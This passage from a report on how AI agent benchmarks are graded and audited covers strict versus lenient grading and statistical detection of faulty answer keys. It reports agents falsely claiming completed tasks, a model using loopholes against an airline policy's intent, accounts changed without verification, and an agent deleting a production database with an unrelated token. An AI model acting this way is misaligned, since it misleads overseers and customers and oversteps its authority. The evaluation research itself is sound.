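The severity of violations matters even more for AgentPex, a tool from *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). It uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules, and LLM judges to check each run against them. The paper applies it to runs from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, which adds telecom support tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned full marks on 58 of its runs, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%).

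Many of these violations were minor. Across all of Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, which the policy forbids. In one run, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings. AgentPex took points off because Claude remarked that the itinerary "now makes more sense" and because it didn't look up the bookings again afterwards. The second look-up came from a plan that AgentPex's own language model had predicted, and the airline's policy didn't require it.

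AgentPex also found more serious faults. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. A raw count of violations counts these the same as a friendly remark, so the 83% doesn't measure how often an agent did something harmful.

### Valid routes that the key rejects

Comparing end states can also deny credit for a good outcome that whoever wrote the answer key didn't foresee. In one tau-bench task that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic economy ticket. The policy allows neither a cancellation nor a change, so the correct response in the answer key is to refuse both. GPT-5 refused and then offered a new booking for $186, which the policy permits, and the customer accepted.

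The simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking and received full marks. With one more turn, it would have made the booking, changed the database and scored zero. Yet the task's written criteria require only that the old reservation stay unchanged, so a new booking would have met them.

Claude Opus 4.5 lost credit in a similar way on tau2-bench's airline tasks, although the case for giving it credit is weaker. Changes to basic economy tickets were banned, and the answer key called for a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes two ways the model got around the ban. Sometimes it cancelled the ticket and booked a new one. At other times it upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin class, where changes are allowed, and then changed the flight.

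Each step followed the wording of the policy, and the customer got the flight they wanted. But the airline presumably banned these changes for a reason, and Anthropic acknowledges that the workarounds conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. When its researchers added that the policy was meant to block every route to a change, the model stopped using the workarounds. The original policy could therefore be read in two ways, only one of which was correct under the answer key.

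Anthropic built a corrected version of the airline tasks that dealt with these loopholes and several other faults in the set-up and grading.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were nearly tied on the original tasks, but Opus 4.5 led by 10 points on the corrected ones. Opus 4.1 gained enough to match Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't break the gains down by cause, so the loopholes may explain only part of them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was correcting a test of its own models. But it submitted its corrections to the benchmark's makers and advised against using the airline tasks to compare models.

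Sierra has since released tau3-bench, which includes many fixes that outside contributors made to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Scores from before and after these fixes aren't directly comparable.

WebArena, in which agents use websites built to resemble real ones, such as shops and forums, has also needed repairs. Zhu and colleagues, who wrote the checklist, found that faults in its string matching inflate agents' measured performance by 5.2%. A grader that uses string matching may give credit whenever a response contains the reference answer, so an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, or even by writing that the right answer is wrong. A repaired version, WebArena Verified, replaces this matching with comparisons suited to each type of answer, and checks the websites' stored data when a task should change it.

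### Agents that report success after failing

An agent can also tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed tau2-bench runs by eight models. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed in its last message that it had completed the task.

Such claims ended 45% of the failed airline runs and nearly half of the failed retail runs, but only 3% of the failed telecom runs. Telecom customers can check some results themselves, which may discourage false claims, though one domain isn't enough to establish this. The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

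Tau2-bench marks these runs as failures, so the false claims don't raise its scores, but they would raise the scores given by any grader that relied on the agent's own report. A success rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that admits it couldn't issue Ana's refund from one that claims it did and leaves her waiting for the money.

Advani then tested whether five LLM judges could tell false reports from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, and they tended to accept confident language as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

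These results rely on tau2-bench's marks, so some of the reports counted as false may have been true. If Opus 4.5 rebooked a customer through a loophole and reported that the new flight was confirmed, tau2-bench would mark the run as a failure and Advani's method would count the message as a false report. Opus 4.5 was among the eight models, and Anthropic's corrections reduced its failure rate on the airline tasks from 30% to 12%. Such faulty marks would inflate the number of false reports and make the judges look worse than they are.

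Advani found the same behaviour in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps in which agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%). The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, but the result doesn't depend on how anyone interpreted a closing message.

The weak performance of these judges isn't directly comparable with Cao and colleagues' finding that 95% of their judge's flags were right. Cao's judge compared an agent's statements with a policy and with tool outputs, while Advani's had to infer from a transcript whether a database had reached the right state. Also, the 95% covers only the runs that Cao's judge flagged, while AUROC also reflects the cases a judge misses. A grader that can inspect the database can check directly whether the refund exists, so an LLM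 judge is more useful for checking what the agent told the customer.

### Combining the checks

MultiVerse grades agents with fixed code and three LLM judges. The code tests whether the final data has the required properties. The first judge compares the agent's changes to the data with those of a reference solution, allows valid alternatives, and looks for unwanted changes elsewhere. The second compares the agent's final message with a reference message. The third reads the whole run and checks whether the agent followed its instructions. Each judge votes three times, and the majority decides. The agent has to pass every check that applies to the task.

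For Ana's refund, the code could confirm that the booking is cancelled and that her card received $420. The first judge could accept a harmless note on her account but object to a refund on someone else's booking. The other judges could check whether the agent got her consent and described the refund correctly.

In the tasks with special instructions, 30.6% of the failed attempts passed every check on the data and the final message but broke an instruction. A grader that ignored the instructions would have wrongly passed these attempts. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because people wrote these tasks so that the instructions would cause models to make mistakes.

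Yang and colleagues had reviewers examine 200 runs. The reviewers agreed with the judges' majority verdicts on 97.5% of the data comparisons, 92% of the final messages and 100% of the instruction checks. The researchers also examined cases in which the fixed code disagreed with the judge that compares data. They estimated that the code had wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts, and they corrected the tests that were too strict. Checking only disagreements can't find errors that the code and the judge share.

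## How strict grading should be when outputs trigger actions

A grader can be strict about the form of a tool call or about its effect. For example, an agent could make either of two errors when refunding Ana's $420. If it puts the amount in quotation marks, the airline's software converts "420.00" to a number and pays her correctly. If it formats the call correctly but enters $4,200, she gets the wrong refund. A grader that checks only form rejects the first call and accepts the second, while a grader that checks only effect does the reverse.

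*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, uses a reward that is strict about form and fairly lenient about effect:

reward = 0.2 (if the response parses) + 0.3 × share of correct tool names + 0.5 × share of correct arguments

The score drops by 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the reference, and a response that doesn't parse gets zero. Under this rule, the $4,200 refund gets full marks for its form and tool name and has two of its three arguments right, for a total of 0.83. A correct refund with a missing bracket gets zero, even though the airline would much prefer that error. Partial credit is reasonable in training, where a model can learn from being nearly right, and the study also reports an exact-match score, under which the $4,200 refund would fail.

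Averaging can hide a wrong amount too. In *Agent Seer* (2026), an LLM judge rates six aspects of a call's arguments, and a wrong value also loses the marks for type, format and relevancy. The argument score is averaged with the scores for using and choosing the tool. A turn with the $4,200 refund would still score about 0.78 out of 1 if everything else earned full marks.

### A valid command that deleted a database

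On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whose account is in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, using an unrelated access token that had authority over the whole account.

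Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and prints the command. Its core is one line:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The agent's command named a real operation and a real volume, and it used a genuine token, so a schema check would have found nothing wrong. Railway's API ran the command immediately, as it would have for a deployment script, although nobody had asked the agent to delete a database.

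Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of the backups. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters.

Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but this didn't cover deletions made through the API. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced the same window for API deletions. An agent can still send the same command, but customers can now undo the deletion within that time.

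### The case for strict grading of form

Software runs the command it receives, whatever the agent meant. If an airline agent's refund call lacks a bracket, the system returns an error and the customer gets no money. Writing a valid call is therefore part of the ability the test should measure. A judge that gives credit for what the agent intended would count this failed refund as a success.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) describes a tool-use test that graded outputs by looking for keywords. Two small Spanish-language security models scored 0.660 and 0.650 on it, but the larger model, with 1.1 billion parameters, was getting credit for mentioning tools in ordinary prose. Santillana then gave both models prompts from their own training examples and required a well-formed call with a sensible argument that wasn't copied from the training answer. The smaller model succeeded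 on all six examples. The larger one failed on every example at each stage of training Santillana checked, with four to six examples per stage. On a separate set of 269 examples, where a well-formed call was enough, the smaller model succeeded on 92.6% and the larger on 10.0%.

A valid call can still be the wrong action. After Santillana retrained the larger model, it wrote well-formed calls on 95.9% of the 269 examples. However, when a prompt mentioned a security flaw or a shell command but needed no tool, the retrained model correctly made no call only 17% of the time, and the smaller model only 9%.

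Stronger models' errors are also mostly in content rather than structure. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4's output fitted the required structure on 99.97% of the text records, so a test that checked only structure would make it look almost perfect. But only 48.6% of its records were correct in every field, although this figure is somewhat too low because exact matching rejects harmless rewording.

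### The case for lenient grading of form

Many answer formats are arbitrary. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to test format compliance, so their common pipeline graded answers by meaning. This is a good argument when a person will read the answer, but a difference that looks trivial to a person may matter when software will read it.

The judge in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) accepts "NYC" in place of "New York" in a restaurant search, on the grounds that both calls would return the same restaurants. That is probably true of a modern search engine, but a tool that looks cities up in a fixed list might return nothing for "NYC". An evaluator can check by running both calls.

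Extra arguments raise the same problem. *AuditKIT* (2026), a set of evaluation tools, lets the evaluator require identical arguments, allow extra ones, or compare only the tool's name. Allowing extra arguments is harmless if the agent adds a note to Ana's booking, but it would be a mistake if the agent added `waive_all_fees=true`.

A second argument for leniency is that deployed systems often catch and repair bad calls. *RubricRefine* (2026) describes a method that checks an agent's code before it runs for problems such as undocumented argument names, missing calls and calls in the wrong order. Some model providers can also force a response to fit a schema. Singh and colleagues tried this with three models on 115 meeting transcripts. The share of valid responses rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by at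 most 3.3 points. Software can therefore remove many structural errors, though not reliably, and it leaves most wrong values in place.

Defenders of strict grading can answer that the evaluator should then test the agent together with its repair software, and give no credit for repairs that the real system wouldn't make. Repairs can also do damage. Suppose a length limit cuts off Ana's refund call after "amount=42". Without repair, the airline's software rejects the call and no refund is issued. A program that adds the missing bracket makes the call valid and refunds $42, even if the agent had more digits left to write.

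Finally, an agent may have several good ways to reach the same result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls "too rigid" and generally favors grading what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise recommends outcome-based checks for complex tasks, which should also cover whether the agent's steps were safe.

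Some steps matter even when the outcome is right. Anthropic's example of a refund evaluation requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. An agent that skipped the identity check might still pay the right person, but only by luck. Cao and colleagues found rule violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes, and argue that production systems must reject such outcomes outright.

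It can also be unclear whose interests a grader should use to judge the outcome. Anthropic's article describes the loophole Claude Opus 4.5 found in an airline's policy as a better solution for the user, even though such workarounds went against the policy's apparent intent. Leniency about an agent's method is therefore easiest to defend when the grader separately checks that the method follows the rules.

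Partial credit is also disputed. Anthropic recommends it, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. *UniToolCall* (2026) reports both a strict score, which is zero if any call in a task is wrong, and a flexible score, which is the share of correct calls. An agent that gets three of four calls right would score 0 on the first and 0.75 on the second. The 0.75 is fair if the fourth call was missing and the customer is still waiting for the refund, but misleading if that call sent the money to someone else.

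### Using the deployed system's own checks

Both sides argue from what would happen in real use, so a natural compromise is to give the grader the same parser, validation and retry rules as the deployed system. If the airline's software converts "420.00" to a number, the grader should too, but if the software rejects it, the agent should get no credit.

Several evaluators recommend something similar. Anthropic advises that the agent under test should work roughly like the one in production. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* loads its trained models in the form they would be deployed in. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends test conditions that reflect real use as far as practical. Agents are outside the guidance's main scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

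For a company testing its own agent, this settles most questions about form. It works less well for a public benchmark, because its users run different software and the same call may succeed in one system and fail in another. The benchmark's makers can still choose one parser, publish its code, and report errors of form separately so that readers with a more forgiving system can adjust the scores. Berriche and colleagues argue more generally that a benchmark's makers should state their scoring choices and put them into code, because nobody can reliably recover those choices from the released files.

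The larger weakness of copying the deployed system's checks is that those checks may be poor. Railway's API accepted the command that deleted PocketOS's database, and a grader that copied the API's checks would have accepted it too. An evaluator can use the copied checks to learn whether a call will run, but still has to examine what the call does.

### One thousand calls and three scores

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, and three graders mark them. The first requires an exact match with the reference call. The second runs each call and checks the effect. The third is an LLM judge that repairs broken calls before it grades them.

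| Kind of call | Number | Exact match | Effect | Judge that repairs calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference exactly | 940 | Right | Right | Right |
| Differs in form but has the right effect | 40 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Malformed, and the software safely rejects it | 15 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Well formed and harmful | 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Score** | 1,000 | **94.0%** | **98.0%** | **99.5%** |

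The exact matcher gives no credit for 40 calls that worked, and the repairing judge gives credit for 15 that did nothing. The effect score of 98.0% is the best estimate of how often the agent does its job.

None of the three scores shows that five calls were harmful. The exact matcher counts them together with 55 harmless failures, and the effect check counts them with 15 harmless failures. The repairing judge fails only those five, but a reader who sees 99.5% can't tell that from the score.

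A second agent makes 980 correct calls and 20 malformed ones, all of which the software rejects. Its effect score is also 98.0%. If a harmful call costs $200 and a rejected one costs $5 of staff time, the first agent's failures cost 5 × $200 + 15 × $5 = $1,075, while the second agent's failures cost 20 × $5 = $100.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) points out that accuracy counts a benign failure, such as returning a result in the wrong format, the same as a catastrophic one, such as deleting a production database. It recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. The comment responds to draft guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

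Retries can raise both the score and the cost. Suppose the software returns the first agent's 15 malformed calls for correction. Twelve then succeed, two fail again, and one becomes a valid but harmful call. The effect score rises from 98.0% to 99.2%, but the cost rises from $1,075 to $1,210 because the agent now makes six harmful calls.

Harmful calls are also easy to miss in a small test. If one in every 200 of an agent's calls is harmful, a test of 100 calls has about a 61% chance of containing none. Even five harmful calls in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 1.2%.

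### When to accept a doubtful call

Sometimes nobody can be sure whether a tool call is right. The agent may have given "medical" as the reason when the reference has "illness", or a program may have guessed at a missing argument. The system must still either run the call or reject it.

Let q be the chance that the call is right. Let Ca be the cost of carrying out a wrong action, and Cr the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting the call has an expected cost of (1 − q) × Ca, and rejecting it has an expected cost of q × Cr. Accepting is cheaper when

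(1 − q) × Ca < q × Cr

which rearranges to

q > Ca / (Ca + Cr)

If a wrong action costs $200 and a needless rejection costs $5, accepting a call is cheaper on average only when its chance of being right is above 200/205, or about 97.6%. A call with a 95% chance of being right is below that threshold, since accepting it would cost $10 on average and rejecting it would cost $4.75.

The threshold depends heavily on the action, as these invented costs show:

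| Action | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a needless rejection | Accept if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a flight | $1 | $5 | 16.7% |
| Issue a refund that staff can reverse | $20 | $5 | 80.0% |
| Issue a refund that nobody can reverse | $200 | $5 | 97.6% |
| Delete a customer database for good | $100,000 | $5 | 99.995% |

An undo option such as Railway's lowers Ca, so a system can afford to accept more doubtful calls.

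Asking the customer to confirm is often better than accepting or rejecting outright. Suppose a confirmation costs $2 of everyone's time and always settles the matter. If a wrong acceptance costs $200 and a wrong rejection costs $5, rejecting is cheapest when q is below 40%, asking is cheapest between 40% and 99%, and accepting is cheapest above 99%.

Estimating q is hard. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide, since the Princeton researchers found that most agents' confidence doesn't predict which tasks they will get right. Similarity scores are a poor guide too. *UniToolCall* accepts an inexact call if its semantic score is at least 0.7, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean the call has a 70% chance of being right.

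A better method is to have people check a sample of calls of the same kind. To show with 95% confidence that more than 97.6% are right, they would need to check about 120 and find no mistakes.

### How the purpose of a test changes the answer

The same rule applies to a grader deciding whether to give credit, but the harm of a wrong grade comes from the decision that the score will inform.

In a test for hazardous abilities, such as writing a working cyberattack, missed credit is the more dangerous error. A developer that wrongly concludes that its model can't do something may release it without the necessary safeguards. False credit leads to unnecessary precautions, which usually do less harm. If overlooking a real ability does 200 units of harm and a false alarm does 5, the threshold for giving credit falls to a 5/205, or 2.4%, probability that the ability is real. An attack program that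 fails only because of a missing bracket should count as a success, since anyone could add the bracket.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to minimize "under-elicitation", which means failing to bring out everything a model can do. Their elicitation methods must also match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model. The provision is mainly about how evaluators prompt and equip a model, but a grader that rejects working attacks over their formatting would also understate the danger.

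That second requirement also limits how lenient the grader should be. If an LLM judge fills in the difficult half of an attack, the score partly measures the judge's ability.

When an evaluator certifies an agent as reliable, false credit becomes the dangerous error, because customers will rely on abilities the agent doesn't have. The Princeton comment compares this with aircraft systems, which must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure. It suggests that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but too low for one that works alone.

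Even when outputs trigger actions, an evaluator can't reject everything doubtful. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in tau-bench made agents look overconfident, because some agents were confident and correct but were marked wrong. On a subset of tasks without the known errors, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own success improved. A certifier should be strict about effects and rules, but rejecting harmless differences in form would make the certificate less accurate.

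OpenAI uses evaluation results in both deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Overly strict tests can hide a dangerous ability, and tests that check too little can make an unreliable agent look dependable.

The purpose also determines how to combine repeated attempts. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has an independent 75% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@3 is 98% and its pass^3 is 42%. Pass@3 better reflects the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly and may need only one success, while pass^3 is more relevant to an airline that needs every refund to be right.

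## How to audit an evaluation from answer key to score

The surest way to find errors in an answer key is to have experts check every answer. But large benchmarks have thousands of questions, so auditors usually start with a statistical method or a language model that flags suspicious ones. The method's precision is the share of flagged questions that turn out to be faulty, and its recall is the share of all faulty questions that it flags. Most studies report only precision, because nobody knows how many faulty questions a large benchmark contains.

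### Disagreement between models and the key

The simplest way to find errors in an answer key is to flag questions where most models disagree with it. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions this way in their cybersecurity benchmarks, and an automated checker searched for outside evidence on 998 of them. It confirmed an error in the answer key for 238 (23.8%), rejected 653 flags and left 107 undecided. The 23.8% is the precision of the flags, not the share of wrong keys in the benchmarks.

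Precision depends on the questions and the models. Most models can easily pick the same tempting wrong option on a hard question, and the weak models in a panel can outvote the strong ones.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), developed for human exams, gives each question, or item, a curve showing the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. This curve should rise with ability. If stronger models do worse on a question than weaker ones, its answer key may be wrong.

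Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a curve with four parameters:

P(match with the key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The other symbols are:

- θ is the model's ability, estimated from its marks on many questions.
- b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
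- a is how steep the curve is.
- c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, such as 25% for guessing among four options.
- d is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key.

d should be close to 1 if the key is right and close to 0 if it is wrong, because the strongest models will nearly always choose the answer that is actually correct. The table shows both curves for a question with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

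| Ability of the model (θ) | Key right (d = 1) | Key wrong (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 26% | 25% |
| 0 (average) | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 (strong) | 99% | 0.4% |

Weak models look the same under both curves, so only the stronger models reveal the error.

Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from questions on which stronger models tended to do better. They then fitted every question twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and compared how probable each curve made the models' actual marks. They ranked the questions by how much better the wrong-key curve fitted.

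The study covered 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is best, and three are factual multiple-choice tests. One flagged question, from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key lists 150 and none of the options is 240.

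The next table gives the precision at the top of the ranking for this method and for two simpler ones on the same data.

| How the questions are ranked | Precision, top 100 | Precision, top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two IRT curves | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Disagreement among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% |

Even plain disagreement reached 73.5% here, so IRT explains only part of the gap between 95% and Berriche and colleagues' 23.8%. The rest must come from differences in the benchmarks, the models, and how each team checked its flags, and from Land and Bikel's figures covering only the 200 most suspicious questions.

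The 95% also depends on labels from GPT-5.4, which labeled each key after reading other models' arguments for and against it. The calculation leaves out questions that GPT-5.4 labeled debatable. The wrong-key curve fitted better on 874 questions in all, and GPT-5.4 labeled the keys for 81% of those wrong or debatable. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious questions and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key that was debatable. Since GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, they repeated the analysis without it, and the ranking barely changed, though this doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share.

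A team with fewer models can still use the method, but less reliably. Precision in the top 100 was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. With seven models, plain disagreement did slightly better (75%).

IRT can also flag a sound question if weak models guess at random and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option. Land and Bikel think this happened with six flagged questions from GPQA-Diamond, which includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly.

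The flagged questions can also help identify models that may have seen a benchmark's labels in training. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on the benchmarks that compare responses, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel couldn't check whether it had seen the labels because its training data isn't public.

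### Statistics on response patterns

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from a common practice, reporting a model's average score as a summary of its ability. This makes sense only if the questions all measure one underlying ability. They prove that, if the average score captures everything the marks reveal about that ability, the marks must follow a simpler IRT curve:

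P(correct) = σ(θ − z)

Here z is the question's difficulty. Every curve now rises with ability, so models that do well on one question should also tend to do well on any other. A question that correlates negatively with another question or with the total score is therefore suspicious.

Suppose four models score 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% on a benchmark. On one question, the two best models fail and the two worst pass. The correlation between the models' results on that question and their total scores is −0.91, so a person should look at the question.

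Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics for each question: its average correlation with the other questions, its correlation with the total score, and a measure of whether its links with the other questions are stronger than chance. They used these to flag questions that may be faulty in nine benchmarks, and human experts confirmed up to 84% of the flagged questions, depending on the benchmark.

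They also tested recall on the 88 GSM8K questions already known to be flawed. Their statistics found more of these than two simpler measures of disagreement among the models. Each statistic ranked many invalid questions near the top and far fewer further down, and no single one found them all. Once the models' marks are available, the analysis takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

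A negative correlation can also occur without an error. If a mathematics benchmark includes a few questions that depend on reading Thai, the models that are best at mathematics may not be the best at reading Thai.

Correlations don't help with a question that every model fails, because its marks don't vary. Land and Bikel found 27 such questions, removed them before fitting their curves, and read them by hand. They judged 22 of the keys wrong and the other five debatable, so it's worth reading any question that every model fails.

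### Groups of language models as reviewers

A language model can read a question to look for faults that marks alone can't reveal. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models relabel 640 examples from four datasets, in which each label records whether a text is consistent with a source passage. They gave each model four differently worded prompts and averaged its probabilities for each of the two labels across the prompts.

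The group's label differed from the existing one on about 182 examples. Two of the researchers re-examined these without seeing either label and concluded that the existing label was wrong in about 84 (46%). That share ranged from 28% in one dataset to 62% in another. It rose with the group's confidence, to over two-thirds when confidence was above 95%. Two of the four models were small even in 2024, so a current group would probably do better.

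### Agents that audit whole tasks

For a coding or research task, a reviewer has to compare the instructions, the reference solution, the tests and the software environment with one another, because each can look reasonable alone and still conflict with another.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BenchGuard, which gives a language model all four parts of a task and has it look for contradictions. It helped them find 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, that the benchmark's makers confirmed. One task is to analyze `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another requires a list of drugs written as chemical codes, but the grading script searches for the drugs' names.

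BenchGuard's own audit found those 12 defects, so they can't be used to measure its recall. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a fairer test because independent experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20. The five-model audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

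The five models also produced 383 findings in total, many of them duplicates. Sorting through the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions took less than an hour and left five likely faults that the experts had missed. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention, and all five models flagged this.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their Auto Benchmark Audit uses Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that can open a task's files and run commands. The agent judges whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the task's instructions, would write a solution that the tests accept. It rates a gap as minor if a competent developer could close it with some work, and major if no expertise could close it.

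In an audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, an agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share with a reported major fault ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

Some of the agent's reports are wrong. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of 56 major findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held for all of the agent's major findings, roughly 19% of the tasks would have a major fault, but the 56 reviewed findings came from only 12 well-known benchmarks.

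The agent also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had separately proposed repairs for 21 issues. Given logs of earlier runs, the agent found 14 exactly and three in part. The share of tasks it reports as faulty also depends on whether minor faults count. On SWE-bench Pro, it reported a major fault in 85 of 731 tasks (12%), far below OpenAI's estimate that about 30% were broken. Including tasks with only minor faults raises the share to 31%, although the agent and OpenAI may not have flagged the same tasks.

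An audit cost about $0.60 per task on average, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

The precision figures for all these methods come from different data and different standards of proof, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Precision | Who confirmed the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Majority disagreement, cybersecurity questions | 24% of 998 | An automated checker with a search tool |
| IRT | 95% of the top 200 | GPT-5.4 |
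| Response-pattern statistics | Up to 84% | Human experts |
| Group of four language models | 46% of 182 | Two of the researchers |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 73% of 56, or 91% with partial matches | Human reviewers |

### What these audits miss

Methods that look for disagreement can't find a wrong key that the models agree with. Nahum and colleagues accepted the original label as correct whenever the group of models agreed with it. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions because every generative model gave the same answer. In most of these, that answer matched the key, so their method couldn't have found an error.

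The remedy is to check a random sample of questions that nobody flagged. Experts should work out the answers before seeing the key, because a person who has seen it may interpret the question to fit it.

Selective repairs can also inflate scores. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and auditors who examine only its 100 failures remove 20 tasks. Its score rises from 80% to 400/480, or 83.3%, even if all 20 tasks were sound. The same bias could affect the leaderboards that Wang and colleagues recalculated. The top agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when they removed tasks with major faults, and to 90.8% when they also removed those with minor ones. Their auditing agent had read logs of agents' runs, so it could have flagged failed tasks more readily than passed ones. They checked and found that it had also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents passed. Selection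 alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but the check doesn't show how much of the increase is real.

Models that help correct an answer key can bias it toward their own answers. If a test has 500 questions and reviewers accept one model's answer on 15 disputed ones, that model's score can rise by up to 3 percentage points whether or not those answers are right. A fluent argument for a wrong answer may also convince reviewers.

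The best evidence that human reviewers can resist this comes from Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, which describes a procedure called audit-then-score. Specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from AI-written research reports. Some claims had known answers, and specialists working alone got only 60.8% of these right. In audit-then-score, a model that disagrees with the key has to submit evidence, which an expert compares with the original reasoning. After four rounds, accuracy on the claims with known answers was 90.9%.

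So the models' arguments helped the experts far more than they misled them, at least on claims with known answers. But the procedure changes the answer key in response to a model's objections and then scores the same model on the new key. A model that raises many objections has more chances to get a doubtful one accepted than a model that raises none.

An auditor can limit this by having experts answer each disputed question before they see the model's answer or the key, as OpenAI's engineers did when they judged SWE-bench Pro tasks before reading the automated analysis. It also helps to use models from several companies to find suspicious questions, and to publish a separate score on the unchanged questions.

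### Testing the grader

An auditor can test a grader without running any model, by giving it responses whose correct marks are already clear.

| Test response | Expected score | A likely fault if the score is different |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer or reference solution | 100% | The matcher rejects the key's own format, or the environment is broken |
| An empty response | 0% | The fallback guesses, or the task requires no change |
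| A random option | 1/k with k options | The options or the key are out of order |
| Every option, one after another | 0% | The matcher searches for the right answer anywhere in the text |
| The right answer in several formats | 100% | The extractor recognises only one of them |

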